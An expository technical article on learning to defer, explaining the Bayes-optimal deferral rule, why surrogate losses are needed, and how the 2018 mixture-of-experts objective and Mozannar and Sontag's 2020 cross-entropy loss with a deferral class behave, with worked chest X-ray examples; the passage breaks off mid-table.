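# Learning to defer as cost-sensitive classification: the 2020 cross-entropy loss with a deferral class

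## The problem of deferring to an expert

Learning to defer is a machine learning problem in which a classifier either labels an input itself or passes it to an expert, whose answer is then final. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the problem in *Predict Responsibly*. They argued that a model in a pipeline with a later decision-maker, such as a judge or a doctor, should be trained for the accuracy of the whole pipeline rather than its own. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a training objective that treats deferral as one more class, and much of the later research extends that proposal or looks for its faults.

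A chest X-ray that either a model or a radiologist can read is a good running example because the model sees only the image, while the radiologist may also open the patient's records. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients, sometimes from the image alone and sometimes with a clinical history consisting of the treating doctor's indications, vital signs and laboratory results. Privacy law and logistics make this history hard to collect for training an AI. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, judged against the pooled opinion of five senior specialists. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best division of labour, most cases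 went to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Learning to defer also assumes that each case goes to one or the other.

Deferral can help only if the model and the expert make mistakes on different images. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, compared an AI with the pooled readings of real radiologists on 324 chest X-rays and found them almost level overall, at 92.0% and 91.9% accuracy. The AI did better on some findings and worse on others, so a good division of cases could have improved on both. But their standard two-way deferral system only matched the AI's 92.0%.

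### The setting

Suppose that every X-ray has exactly one of three true labels: pneumonia, heart failure, or neither. (Real collections allow several findings per image, but one label keeps the arithmetic short.) Let x be the image, y its true label, and m the label the radiologist gave. The training data are triples (x, y, m). The records, z, influenced m but are not in the training data, and the model never receives them.

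The expert, M, is the person or system that makes the prediction when the model defers, and m is the expert's prediction on one example. Training does not change the expert. It requires only a sample of the expert's past decisions paired with the true labels, not an account of how the expert reasons.

The system itself consists of two functions. The classifier h takes an image and names a class. The rejector r takes the same image and outputs 0 or 1: at r(x) = 0 the classifier answers, at r(x) = 1 the radiologist does. On a single triple the system's error is

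ℓ(h, r; x, y, m) = 𝟙{r(x) = 0} · 𝟙{h(x) ≠ y} + 𝟙{r(x) = 1} · 𝟙{m ≠ y},

where 𝟙{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is the deferral loss. Only one of its two terms can be active on any example, so the loss is 0 when the reader in charge is right and 1 when that reader is wrong. Its average over all patients is the error rate of the hospital's combined system.

Mozannar and Sontag define the problem more generally, with an arbitrary cost for the classifier's answer and another for the expert's. A hospital could, for example, add a charge for the radiologist's time. If a fixed charge replaces the expert's errors, the problem becomes the older one of rejection at a constant cost. Most of their theory concerns the plain error count above.

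### The best possible rule

Two kinds of probability determine how well any system can do. The first is η_y(x), the probability that the true label is y given the image x. The second is a(x) = P(M = Y | X = x), the probability that the expert is right given the image. The values η_y(x) sum to one over the classes, but a(x) is not part of that sum and can take any value between 0 and 1.

If h and r can be any functions, the choice for one image doesn't constrain the choice for another, so we can minimize the average loss by minimizing the expected loss at each x separately. At a given x there are four options, which are to answer with one of the three classes or to defer. Answering with class k is wrong with probability 1 − η_k(x), and deferring is wrong with probability 1 − a(x).

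Among the three answers, the one with the smallest error is the class with the largest η. So the best classifier is

h*(x) = the class y with the largest η_y(x),

and its error at x is 1 − max η_y(x). Deferring is at least as good when 1 − a(x) ≤ 1 − max η_y(x), which rearranges to

r*(x) = 1 if a(x) ≥ max η_y(x), and 0 otherwise.

Statisticians call this the Bayes rule for the problem (not to be confused with Bayes' theorem) and its error rate the Bayes risk. At a tie, both actions err equally often, so either choice gives the same risk. Mozannar and Sontag defer at ties, while Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, state the same rule but let the model answer at ties.

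For an image with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for pneumonia, heart failure and neither, the three answers have error probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If the radiologist is right on such images with probability a = 0.6, deferring has error probability 0.4, so the system should defer. If a = 0.4, deferring has error probability 0.6, so the system should answer "pneumonia", which has error probability 0.5.

A rule based only on the model's confidence cannot distinguish the two cases, because the model is equally unsure in both, even though the right decisions are opposite. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that is poor at recognizing non-pigmented tumours. It should not defer these tumours to a doctor who is even worse at recognizing them. Conversely, a model that is right on 95% of some kind of image should still defer on those images if the expert is right on 97%.

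Where could the radiologist's 0.6 come from, when the best guess from the image is right only half the time? It has to come from the records. Suppose the radiologist had nothing but the image. Then, for a fixed x, the guess carries no further information about the label, and

a(x) = Σ_y P(M = y | X = x) · η_y(x).

This is a weighted average of the η's, so it can never exceed the largest of them. A radiologist who chose pneumonia half the time and heart failure the other half would be right with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is the second case above. A radiologist can reach 0.6 only by using information that the image does not contain. Mozannar and Sontag similarly remark that if specialists assigned X-ray labels from the image alone, a classifier with enough data and a rich enough model could predict those labels perfectly and would not need an expert. Actual data and models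 are limited, so an expert with no extra information may well beat the classifier that a hospital can train.

The records also make a(x) an average over information that is not in x. Suppose useful records exist for half of the patients with this kind of image, whatever their diagnosis, and the radiologist is right 80% of the time with them and 40% without. Then a(x) = 0.6, and the best rule defers all of these patients, for an error of 40%. A rejector that was also given which patients had records would defer only those, reducing the error to 35%. The rule above is still the best available when the rejector is given only x.

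### Why training needs a surrogate

The hospital does not know η and a. It has only a finite set of triples, and gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn, cannot find the h and r that make the fewest errors on them. Gradient descent calculates how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change usually has no effect on the number of errors. If the network's score for pneumonia is 2.0 and the next highest score is 1.0, raising the 2.0 to 2.001 changes neither the answer nor the loss. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and at the few points where an answer flips, the loss jumps and has no slope. In *Training a Classifier*, Grosse tells his students that for ordinary classification "gradient descent will go nowhere." The deferral loss has this problem in both h and r. Other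 search methods do not solve it, because minimizing deferral losses directly is computationally intractable for most classes of models, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025).

The standard remedy is to minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the error count during training. Grosse describes this as replacing a trusted loss with one that is less trusted but easier to optimize.

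For ordinary classification the usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which relies on the softmax. The network outputs one real number per class, the scores g_1, …, g_K, and the softmax turns them into positive shares that sum to one:

q_k = exp(g_k) / Σ_j exp(g_j).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the share on the true class, −log q_y. The loss here is 0.41 if the patient has pneumonia and 2.41 if the patient has neither disease. Any change in a score now changes the loss, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. The loss is also convex in the scores (roughly, bowl-shaped), so any point where all the slopes are zero is a global minimum.

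When the same image can come with different labels, the cross-entropy averaged over the labels at x is −Σ_y η_y(x) log q_y. The slope of this average with respect to the score g_k is q_k − η_k(x). The average is smallest when all the slopes are zero, which happens when every share equals the corresponding probability. For the example image, the minimizing shares are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the most probable class has the highest score. Minimizing cross-entropy over all functions thus also gives the classifier with the lowest expected number of errors.

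This property is called Bayes-consistency. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives a precise version for deferral, which requires that whenever a sequence of models brings the expected surrogate loss towards its lowest attainable value, the error of the resulting decisions must approach the Bayes risk. Minimizing a surrogate without this property can lead to wrong decisions however much data there is. For example, the minimizer might wrongly defer the image with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.4, and training on more X-rays would only make that error more certain.

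Bayes-consistency is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because it concerns minimizers over all functions and expected losses that could be determined exactly only with unlimited data. A hospital trains a network of limited size on data from a limited number of patients. According to *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012), a guarantee of this type still holds when the class of models is rich enough to contain the Bayes-optimal predictor. But Mozannar and Sontag cite the same paper for the result that, when even the best linear separator makes some errors, training a linear separator with a convex surrogate can produce an arbitrarily high error rate. For deferral, *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Mozannar and colleagues with the finding that Bayes-consistent surrogates can fail to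 find a good linear classifier and rejector even when some linear pair makes no errors.

### Deferral as a choice among costs

The Bayes rule picked the option with the smallest of four error probabilities. Three of the options were classes, which suggests treating the fourth, deferral, in the same way, as an option with a cost. Cost-sensitive classification is the general problem of choosing among options when some mistakes are worse than others. Mistaking one species of bacterium for another, for example, may matter little or may send a patient home with the wrong drug. In the classic statement, from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the best decision is the option with the lowest expected cost given the input.

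Costs can be specified with a single matrix or with a separate vector for each example (Chung, Lin and Yang, 2015, *Cost-aware Pre-training for Multiclass Cost-sensitive Deep Learning*). With a matrix, the cost of a mistake depends only on the true and predicted classes, so deferral needs the vectors. The first four rows below are possible patients with the example image, and the last two give the expected costs.

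| True label y | Radiologist's label m | Cost of "pneumonia" | Cost of "heart failure" | Cost of "neither" | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | pneumonia | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pneumonia | heart failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| heart failure | heart failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | pneumonia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *expected, a = 0.6* | | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.4** |
| *expected, a = 0.4* | | **0.5** | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

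The first two patients have the same disease but different costs of deferring, because the radiologist caught it in the first and missed it in the second. A cost matrix indexed by the true class can't represent this difference. For the first patient, answering "pneumonia" and deferring are both correct and have zero cost, whereas ordinary classification has exactly one correct answer.

Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost gives the same decisions as the Bayes rule: defer in the first case and answer "pneumonia" in the second. But the hospital doesn't know the expected costs in the last two rows. Its data consist of rows like the first four, usually with no image appearing twice. Cross-entropy on the true labels covers the three class columns but leaves out the radiologist. The problem is to find a training objective that is smooth enough for gradient descent, can be computed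 from the triples alone, and leads to the rule based on all four columns.

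## The mixture-of-experts objective of 2018

Madras and colleagues named learning to defer in a paper whose conference version appeared in 2018. They also introduced a smooth training objective for the combined system, based on likelihood instead of the error count. The goal was to find the classifier and the deferral decisions that make the true labels in the training data most probable.

### A likelihood for the whole system

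Their labels are binary, and their expert (they write "decision-maker") reports a probability instead of a bare label. Let p_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y, and d_y the probability that the expert gives to it. Let s be 1 if the example goes to the expert and 0 if the classifier keeps it. The system's likelihood on one example is

p_y^(1−s) · d_y^s,

which is p_y when the classifier answers and d_y when the expert does. Multiplying over all examples and taking the negative logarithm gives a sum of terms

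(1 − s) · (−log p_y) + s · (−log d_y).

This has the shape of the deferral loss, with a log loss in place of each error indicator. The classifier's part now has a slope, but s still jumps between 0 and 1. Madras and colleagues therefore let a second network, the gate, output a probability of deferral π(x), treat s as a coin that lands on 1 with that probability, and minimize the expected loss:

(1 − π(x)) · (−log p_y) + π(x) · (−log d_y).

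The 2018 objective is based on the mixture-of-experts model of the early 1990s, in which a gating network divides the inputs among several models and all of them are trained together. In that literature, each model is called an "expert". The 2018 objective has only two experts, and of these, training adjusts only the classifier.

If the expert gave an example's true label a higher probability than the classifier did, raising π lowers the loss; otherwise, lowering π does. Training the gate and classifier together is attractive because the factor 1 − π makes the classifier's own loss hardly count where π is close to 1, so a small network can use its limited capacity on the cases it will handle itself.

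In training, Madras and colleagues estimate the expectation by drawing s once per example. A coin flip has no slope with respect to π, so they use the Concrete relaxation, which replaces the flip with a smooth function of π and some random noise. For two outcomes it is

s̃ = σ( [log(π / (1 − π)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / τ ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and τ is a positive constant called the temperature. As τ shrinks, s̃ comes ever closer to a true coin flip with probability π. At any positive τ it is a fraction that varies smoothly with π, so gradient descent can work through it. The sampling is not strictly necessary, since the expectation is just the weighted average above. Mozannar and Sontag report that the code released with the paper in fact uses the probability itself.

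The gate receives both x and the classifier's output, so by default gradient descent also adjusts the classifier's predictions to make them more useful as input to the gate. Madras and colleagues suggest that it can help to stop the gradient along this path, so that the classifier remains a good predictor on its own. If only this path is blocked, the classifier's loss keeps its weight of 1 − π and the classifier can still specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe a stronger version, in which the classifier trains on plain cross-entropy alongside the gate and no longer adapts to the expert at all.

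At test time there is no coin. The system defers whenever π(x) > 0.5.

### Tests with simulated experts

Data pairing real decisions with true outcomes were hard to find, so Madras and colleagues simulated the expert on two real datasets. COMPAS, released by ProPublica, contains criminal defendants' records, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Heritage Health contains insurance records, and the task is to predict whether a patient's score on the Charlson Index, a measure of accompanying illnesses, is above zero. In both cases, the expert was a second neural network given one extra piece of information.

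| Dataset | Training / test examples | What only the expert saw | Expert's error | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7,718 / 3,309 | whether the defendant reoffended violently | 24% | 29% |
| Heritage Health | 46,769 / 20,044 | the patient's primary condition group | 16% | 21% |

The extra fact in COMPAS is artificial, since it reveals the answer for every violent reoffender and adds nothing about anyone else. But it does reproduce the situation of the radiologist who has the records.

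Madras and colleagues used this accurate expert, and another that they had deliberately trained to be biased, mainly to study fairness. They added a penalty for differences in error rates between groups (race in COMPAS, age in Heritage Health) and found that learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning, which penalizes every deferral by a fixed amount. The published results for these two experts, though, come from a simpler method without a trained gate. It defers when an existing classifier's score falls between two thresholds chosen by random search.

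Only the third scenario tests the gate itself. Madras and colleagues made the expert inconsistent by flipping its predictions with 30% probability for defendants below the mean age in COMPAS and for male patients in Heritage Health. If the expert's error on younger defendants started at the average of 24%, the flips would raise it to about 40% (0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.76). The flips made the expert less accurate overall than the classifier. A pair of thresholds on the classifier's score cannot correct for this, because the score does not show which cases belong to the group where the expert is unreliable.

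The gate sent more of the reliable group and fewer of the unreliable group to the expert than rejection learning did, and the resulting system was more accurate at every deferral rate. The best systems were more accurate than either the expert or the classifier alone, so even an expert who was worse on average was worth keeping. On COMPAS, roughly the first 40% of deferrals improved the system's accuracy. The most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy on their weakest subgroup.

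This is decent evidence that the gate can find a region where an expert is weak, at least when a single recorded attribute marks the region. It doesn't settle whether the gate puts the boundary in the right place.

### What the multiclass loss minimizes

Mozannar and Sontag extended the objective to any number of classes. Let p_k now be the classifier's softmax shares over the classes alone, with no share for deferral, and let π come from a separate two-way softmax. Their version is

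L_mix = (1 − π(x)) · (−log p_y) + π(x) · 𝟙{m ≠ y}.

The expert's term differs from the one in the original. The training triples (x, y, m) include the expert's label but not its probability, so L_mix assigns the expert a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

To find the optimum, take one image x and average over the labels and the expert's answers that go with it. The expected loss is

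(1 − π) · [−Σ_k η_k log p_k] + π · (1 − a),

with η_k and a evaluated at x. The bracket is the ordinary expected cross-entropy, whose minimum is again at p_k = η_k. That holds for any value of π below 1, because the gate only multiplies the bracket by a positive number. So if the classifier can be any function, it learns η, whoever the expert is.

Substituting η for p turns the bracket into the entropy of the label,

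H(η) = −Σ_k η_k log η_k,

a measure of how uncertain the label is given the image. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. What remains is (1 − π) · H(η) + π · (1 − a), a weighted average of two fixed numbers, and the way to minimize a weighted average is to put all the weight on the smaller number. The gate therefore moves towards π = 0 if H(η) < 1 − a and towards π = 1 if H(η) > 1 − a. (A softmax never quite reaches either end, so the scores drift off to infinity.) With ties going to the expert, L_mix defers when

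H(η) ≥ 1 − a,

whereas the best rule defers when 1 − max η ≥ 1 − a.

Suppose η = (0.8, 0.2) and the expert is wrong with probability 0.3. The classifier would be wrong with probability 0.2, so the best rule is to let it answer. But the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.179 + 0.322 = 0.50 nats. This is more than 0.3, so the minimizer of L_mix defers, and the error rate on such images is 30% instead of 20%. Mozannar and Sontag used the same comparison to prove that L_mix is not Bayes-consistent.

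The result is worse for the chest X-ray from earlier, with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its entropy is 1.03 nats, which exceeds any expert's error probability, since that is at most 1. A system that minimizes L_mix would therefore defer this image even to a radiologist who is always wrong, although answering "pneumonia" is right half the time.

Both mistakes are in the same direction, and at the optimum they always are. Every η_k is at most max η, so every −ln η_k is at least −ln(max η), and the same is true of their weighted average, H(η). Also, −ln t ≥ 1 − t for every positive t. Putting the two together,

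H(η) ≥ −ln(max η) ≥ 1 − max η.

Entropy in nats is therefore never below the classifier's error probability. If L_mix lets the classifier answer, then 1 − max η ≤ H(η) < 1 − a, and the best rule lets it answer too. So L_mix can err only by deferring too much, and it does so whenever the expert's error probability lies strictly between 1 − max η and H(η). With two classes the gap looks like this:

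| Larger of the two η's | Classifier's error | Entropy in nats | Entropy ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 3.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.4 |

In the second row, an expert who makes nearly four times as many mistakes as the classifier still gets the case.

### Why a different charge does not repair it

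The problem is that L_mix compares the classifier's log loss, in nats, with the expert's probability of error, which is in different units. An obvious remedy is to assign the expert a log loss too, as Madras and colleagues did. But if the data contain only the expert's labels, the researcher has to make up the expert's probabilities. For a ten-class problem, Mozannar and Sontag gave the expert a loss near zero for a right answer and −log(1/10) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for a wrong one, as if an expert who errs had been guessing uniformly. The gate then defers when H(η) ≥ 2.30 × (1 − a).

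Take η = (0.6, 0.4, 0, …, 0) and an expert who is wrong with probability 0.35. The best rule defers, since the classifier would be wrong with probability 0.4. But the entropy is 0.67 and the expert's expected loss is 2.30 × 0.35 = 0.81, so the gate picks the classifier. The system now defers too little, a mistake that the plain L_mix cannot make at its optimum. It can also still defer too much. If one class has probability 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.79. An expert who is wrong 60% of the time has an expected loss of 1.38, so the gate defers, though the classifier would be wrong 50% of the time.

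Tuning the charge is no way out. A fixed charge c would give the right decisions only if entropy were always c times the classifier's error, and the last column of the table shows that ratio running from 1.4 to 5.6 with only two classes. (When Mozannar and Sontag trained with the charge of ln 10 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gate mostly learned never to defer, for reasons that have more to do with the course of training than with the optimum.)

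If the expert supplies real probabilities, as in the original objective, both losses are log losses and can be compared directly. The gate then selects whichever of the expert and the classifier gives the true label the higher log-likelihood on average, which can still be the wrong choice for someone counting errors. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time but always puts 0.9999 on the chosen one of two labels. The expert's expected log loss is about 0.1 × 9.21 = 0.92, while a classifier that can do no better than a coin flip has 0.69. The gate therefore gives the case to the classifier, and the system is right half the time. A hospital that acts on the probabilities themselves might want to penalize such overconfidence, but a hospital that wants the fewest wrong diagnoses would not choose this gate.

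The units also match if both sides are error counts. Mozannar and Sontag point out that replacing −log p_y with 𝟙{h(x) ≠ y} would make L_mix consistent. The expected loss at x becomes (1 − π)(1 − η_h(x)) + π(1 − a), so the best h(x) is the most probable class, and the gate correctly compares 1 − max η with 1 − a. However, the classifier's term is again flat almost everywhere. A smooth substitute is 1 − p_y, whose expected value reaches its minimum, 1 − max η, when the classifier assigns all its probability to the most probable class. But 1 − p_y is not convex in the scores, and its slope nearly vanishes when p_y is close to 0, so gradient descent makes little progress on the examples that the classifier gets most badly wrong.

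L_mix is not jointly convex in the classifier's and the gate's scores either. However, it has one guarantee that many consistent losses lack, which applies when some available classifier and rejector make no errors. A later linear example shows why this guarantee matters.

### Mixing the predictions instead of the losses

Two years after the conference paper, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tried a similar weighted sum of losses, plus a price c for each query to the human. They found that training was often unstable, and suspected that predictions and gate could change sharply from one region to the next, which gives a rapidly shifting training signal. (With log loss and a bare human label there is a cruder problem, as the charge for a wrong label is −log 0, which is infinite.) So they moved the mixture inside the loss. In the notation used here, with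 log loss and the human's label taken as final, their objective is

−log( π(x) · 𝟙{m = y} + (1 − π(x)) · p_y ) + c · π(x).

Training now treats the system's output as a blend of the classifier's and the human's answers. The system cannot blend them at run time, because it must decide whether to consult the human before seeing the label. Wilder and colleagues found a cut-off at π = 0.5 too naive and used a rule that also depends on the classifier's confidence: consult the human if (1 − π) · max p < π.

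Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with the usual two-step approach, which trains the classifier alone and then adds a query policy. The first task was Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort galaxies into five classes. A single volunteer's label represented the human, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the ground truth. The second was CAMELYON16, with 127 slides of lymph nodes that a panel of pathologists had searched for breast cancer under time pressure. On Galaxy Zoo, joint training reduced the total of errors and query costs by 10 to 15% for a one-layer network and by 29% for a two-layer one. On CAMELYON16, it reduced the total by up to 20% with one layer, but the two approaches tied for a two-layer network with 50 hidden units. When the researchers reduced the hidden units to 20, joint training again did better, by up to 15%. This pattern fits the earlier point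 that the weight 1 − π helps when the classifier is too small to learn everything.

*Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) extended the blend to a team of several experts and one classifier. A softmax assigns every member a weight, the team's prediction is the weighted average of the members' answers, and the training loss is the cross-entropy of that average. At test time, only the answer of the member with the largest weight is used. The experiments used 24,783 tweets and 2 to 20 simulated experts, who differed in how well they judged tweets in African-American English. The team's accuracy was on average 6.76% above a lone classifier's and 7.92% above the best expert's. It was also 3.66% above that of the method in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021), which adds the classifier's own loss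 to the log loss of a weighted committee vote.

Blending removes the infinite loss but does not ensure correct decisions. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) correctly conclude that the loss of Hemmer and colleagues is inconsistent, but their printed proof does not establish this. It uses the inequality log z ≤ z − 1 in the wrong direction, and it lets the label distribution change with the tolerance, although consistency is defined for a fixed distribution. Their example also has an expert who is never wrong, so under a fixed distribution in which both labels occur, the loss can approach its minimum of zero only if the expert's weight approaches 1, which gives the right decision.

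An expert who is sometimes wrong gives a counterexample that works. Suppose that two diagnoses are equally likely given the image, η = (0.5, 0.5), and that the expert is right with probability a = 0.7 whichever of them is true. By symmetry the best classifier shares are 0.5 and 0.5. The blend gives the true label a probability of π + (1 − π)/2 = (1 + π)/2 when the expert is right and (1 − π)/2 when the expert is wrong, so the expected loss is

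−0.7 · log((1 + π)/2) − 0.3 · log((1 − π)/2).

Its slope is zero when 0.7/(1 + π) = 0.3/(1 − π), which gives π = 0.4. The classifier's weight is then 0.6, so the classifier decides and is wrong half the time, whereas the expert would be wrong 30% of the time. More generally, if the expert's accuracy a is above one half, the expert's optimal weight is 2a − 1, so the expert decides on such an image only if a exceeds 0.75.

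The blend is correct as a forecast, since it puts (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 on the expert's label, which is exactly how often that label is right. The error arises when the system uses the weights to rank the team members. Hemmer and colleagues describe each weight as the probability that the member answers correctly, but here the expert's weight is 0.4 and that probability is 0.7. The run-time rule of Wilder and colleagues does better on this image. With no penalty for queries, the system consults the expert because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 is less than 0.4. Under the same rule, however, it keeps the image whenever the expert's accuracy a lies between 0.5 and two thirds.

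Verma and colleagues also tested the mixture of Hemmer and colleagues on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, going from 2 to 10 simulated experts by adding increasingly accurate ones. On hate speech it performed about as well as two consistent losses of their own. On the other two tasks its accuracy at times fell below that of a classifier with no experts. One of the two consistent losses also fell below that classifier, so inconsistency is probably not the whole explanation. The mixture's estimates of how often each expert is right were extremely poor, as one would expect if they come from weights like the 0.4 above.

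## The 2020 loss: deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's own loss trains a single network, without a gate, to choose among the four columns of the example X-ray's cost table, which are the three diagnoses and deferral. One softmax covers all four, so "ask the radiologist" is one more class that the network can predict.

### From deferral to costs

Write ⊥ for the option of deferring. With K classes there are K + 1 options, and each training triple (x, y, m) fixes a cost for every one of them:

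- c(y) = 0 for the true class,
- c(k) = 1 for every other class k,
- c(⊥) = 𝟙{m ≠ y}, which is 0 if the expert was right and 1 if the expert was wrong.

A predictor for this problem picks one of the K + 1 options and incurs its cost. The pick determines both the rejector and the classifier. If the pick is a class, then r(x) = 0 and h(x) is that class. If the pick is ⊥, then r(x) = 1 and h(x) doesn't affect the loss. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) sets h(x) to class 1 in that case as a placeholder. The cost of the pick equals the deferral loss on the triple, so a predictor has a low average cost exactly when the corresponding deferral system has a low error rate. This is a reduction from learning to defer to cost-sensitive classification.

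### From costs to a smooth loss

Like the error count, the cost of the chosen option is flat, so gradient descent needs a surrogate here too. Ordinary cross-entropy minimizes −log q_y, which raises the share of the true class. When several options have different costs, a natural extension is to minimize a weighted sum of −log q_i over all the options.

The costs themselves would be the wrong weights. Minimizing −log q_i raises q_i, so low-cost options should get the large weights, but weighting by cost gives them the small ones. Flipping the sign gives Σ c(i) log q_i, which does push down the high-cost options but has no minimum. The sum falls without limit as the share q_i of any option with a positive cost approaches zero, so training could lower the loss forever by making "neither" ever less likely for one pneumonia patient. The sum is also concave in the scores (shaped like an upside-down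 bowl).

Mozannar and Sontag instead weight each option by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive option for the same example:

L̃_CE = −Σ_i (max_j c(j) − c(i)) · log q_i,

where i and j run over all K + 1 options. No cost exceeds the maximum, so no weight is negative. That is enough for convexity. Each term −log q_i equals log Σ_k exp(g_k) − g_i, which is convex in the scores, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function.

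Subtracting from the maximum also preserves the ranking of the options. Among patients who share an image, the average weight on option i is the expected maximum cost minus the expected cost of i. The expected maximum is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected cost has the highest average weight. Subtracting from any constant above the maximum would preserve the ranking too, but it would put some weight on every option, including the worst, for every patient.

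In ordinary classification, the true class has cost 0 and every other class has cost 1. The true class then gets weight 1 and the others get weight 0, so the surrogate reduces to the usual cross-entropy loss, −log q_y.

The formula also works with costs other than 0 and 1. Suppose the hospital counts the radiologist's time as a cost of 0.3, added to the cost of any error. For a pneumonia patient whom the radiologist diagnoses correctly, the costs of pneumonia, heart failure, neither and deferral are (0, 1, 1, 0.3), and the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0.7). If the radiologist is wrong, the costs are (0, 1, 1, 1.3) and the weights are (1.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0). The two wrong diagnoses each get a weight of 0.3 because they cost 1, while deferring to a radiologist who is wrong costs 1.3.

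For a deferral cost c between 0 and 1, the general formula simplifies to −log q_y − (1 − c) · log q_⊥, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) describe in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. They suggest normalizing larger costs to fit this range, but a hospital that scaled down only the cost of deferring, and left the cost of a wrong diagnosis at 1, would understate the cost of deferring to its radiologists.

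### The loss for a single expert

With the 0-1 costs there is always at least one wrong class, so the maximum is always 1. The true class gets weight 1 − 0 = 1, every other class gets 1 − 1 = 0, and deferral gets 1 − 𝟙{m ≠ y} = 𝟙{m = y}. Only two terms of the sum can survive:

L_CE = −log q_y − 𝟙{m = y} · log q_⊥.

For a patient with pneumonia, a network might give scores of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for heart failure, 0 for neither and 1 for deferral. The softmax over all four scores gives shares of about 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20.

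If the radiologist called it heart failure, the costs are (0, 1, 1, 1), the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the loss is −log 0.53 = 0.63. This is ordinary cross-entropy with four classes, where deferral counts as a wrong answer, just as "heart failure" and "neither" do.

If the radiologist called it pneumonia, the costs are (0, 1, 1, 0) and the weights are (1, 0, 0, 1). The loss is −log 0.53 − log 0.20 = 0.63 + 1.63 = 2.25 (the terms are rounded). Training now favors two options at once.

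The two pulls compete, because the shares sum to one. The loss on such a patient is smallest when pneumonia and deferral have one half each, and its value there is 2 log 2 = 1.39. It can't reach zero. The deferral loss is more relaxed about this patient. Mao and colleagues rewrite that loss, for a chosen option s and a deferral cost c, as

c · 𝟙{s ≠ y} + (1 − c) · 𝟙{s ≠ y and s ≠ ⊥}.

When the expert is right, c = 0 and only the second term is left, which is zero if the system either predicts y or defers. L_CE replaces the indicator in that term with −log q_y − log q_⊥, so a low share on either option raises the loss, even when the other option's share is high.

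Mozannar and Sontag also arrived at the same loss by looking for an enlarged set of labels that would make the deferral problem equivalent to ordinary classification. This amounts to copying every example that the expert gets right, labelling the copy "defer", and training an ordinary classifier on the originals and copies together. If a radiologist reads 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, the hospital has 1,900 training examples, made up of the original 1,000 with their diagnoses and 900 copies labelled "defer". The cross-entropy summed over these 1,900 examples equals L_CE summed over the original 1,000.

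The copies give some idea of why the loss should lead to good decisions. Among patients with the same image, the label "defer" appears in proportion to how often the expert is right, and each diagnosis appears in proportion to how often it is true. Those are the a(x) and η_y(x) that the best rule compares. (Mozannar and Sontag prove that L_CE is Bayes-consistent, and the proof makes this comparison exact.)

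### What each training step does to the scores

The gradient follows from the expression for −log q_i above. The slope of log Σ_k exp(g_k) with respect to g_j is q_j, so the slope of −log q_i with respect to g_j is q_j − 𝟙{i = j}. Let v_i be the weight on option i and N the sum of the weights, which is 1 when the expert is wrong and 2 when the expert is right. Adding up the weighted slopes gives

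∂L_CE / ∂g_i = N · q_i − v_i.

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a negative slope raises the score and a positive one lowers it.

| Score | Slope, expert wrong | Slope, expert right |
|---|---|---|
| True class | q_y − 1: always up | 2q_y − 1: up if the share is below ½, down if above |
| Any other class | q_k: down | 2q_k: down, twice as hard |
| Deferral | q_⊥: down | 2q_⊥ − 1: up if the share is below ½, down if above |

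Suppose that an untrained network gives every option a score of 0, so that every share is ¼, and take one step of size 1 directly on the scores. (A real step changes the network's weights, and the scores only through them.)

| | Pneumonia (true) | Heart failure | Neither | Defer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
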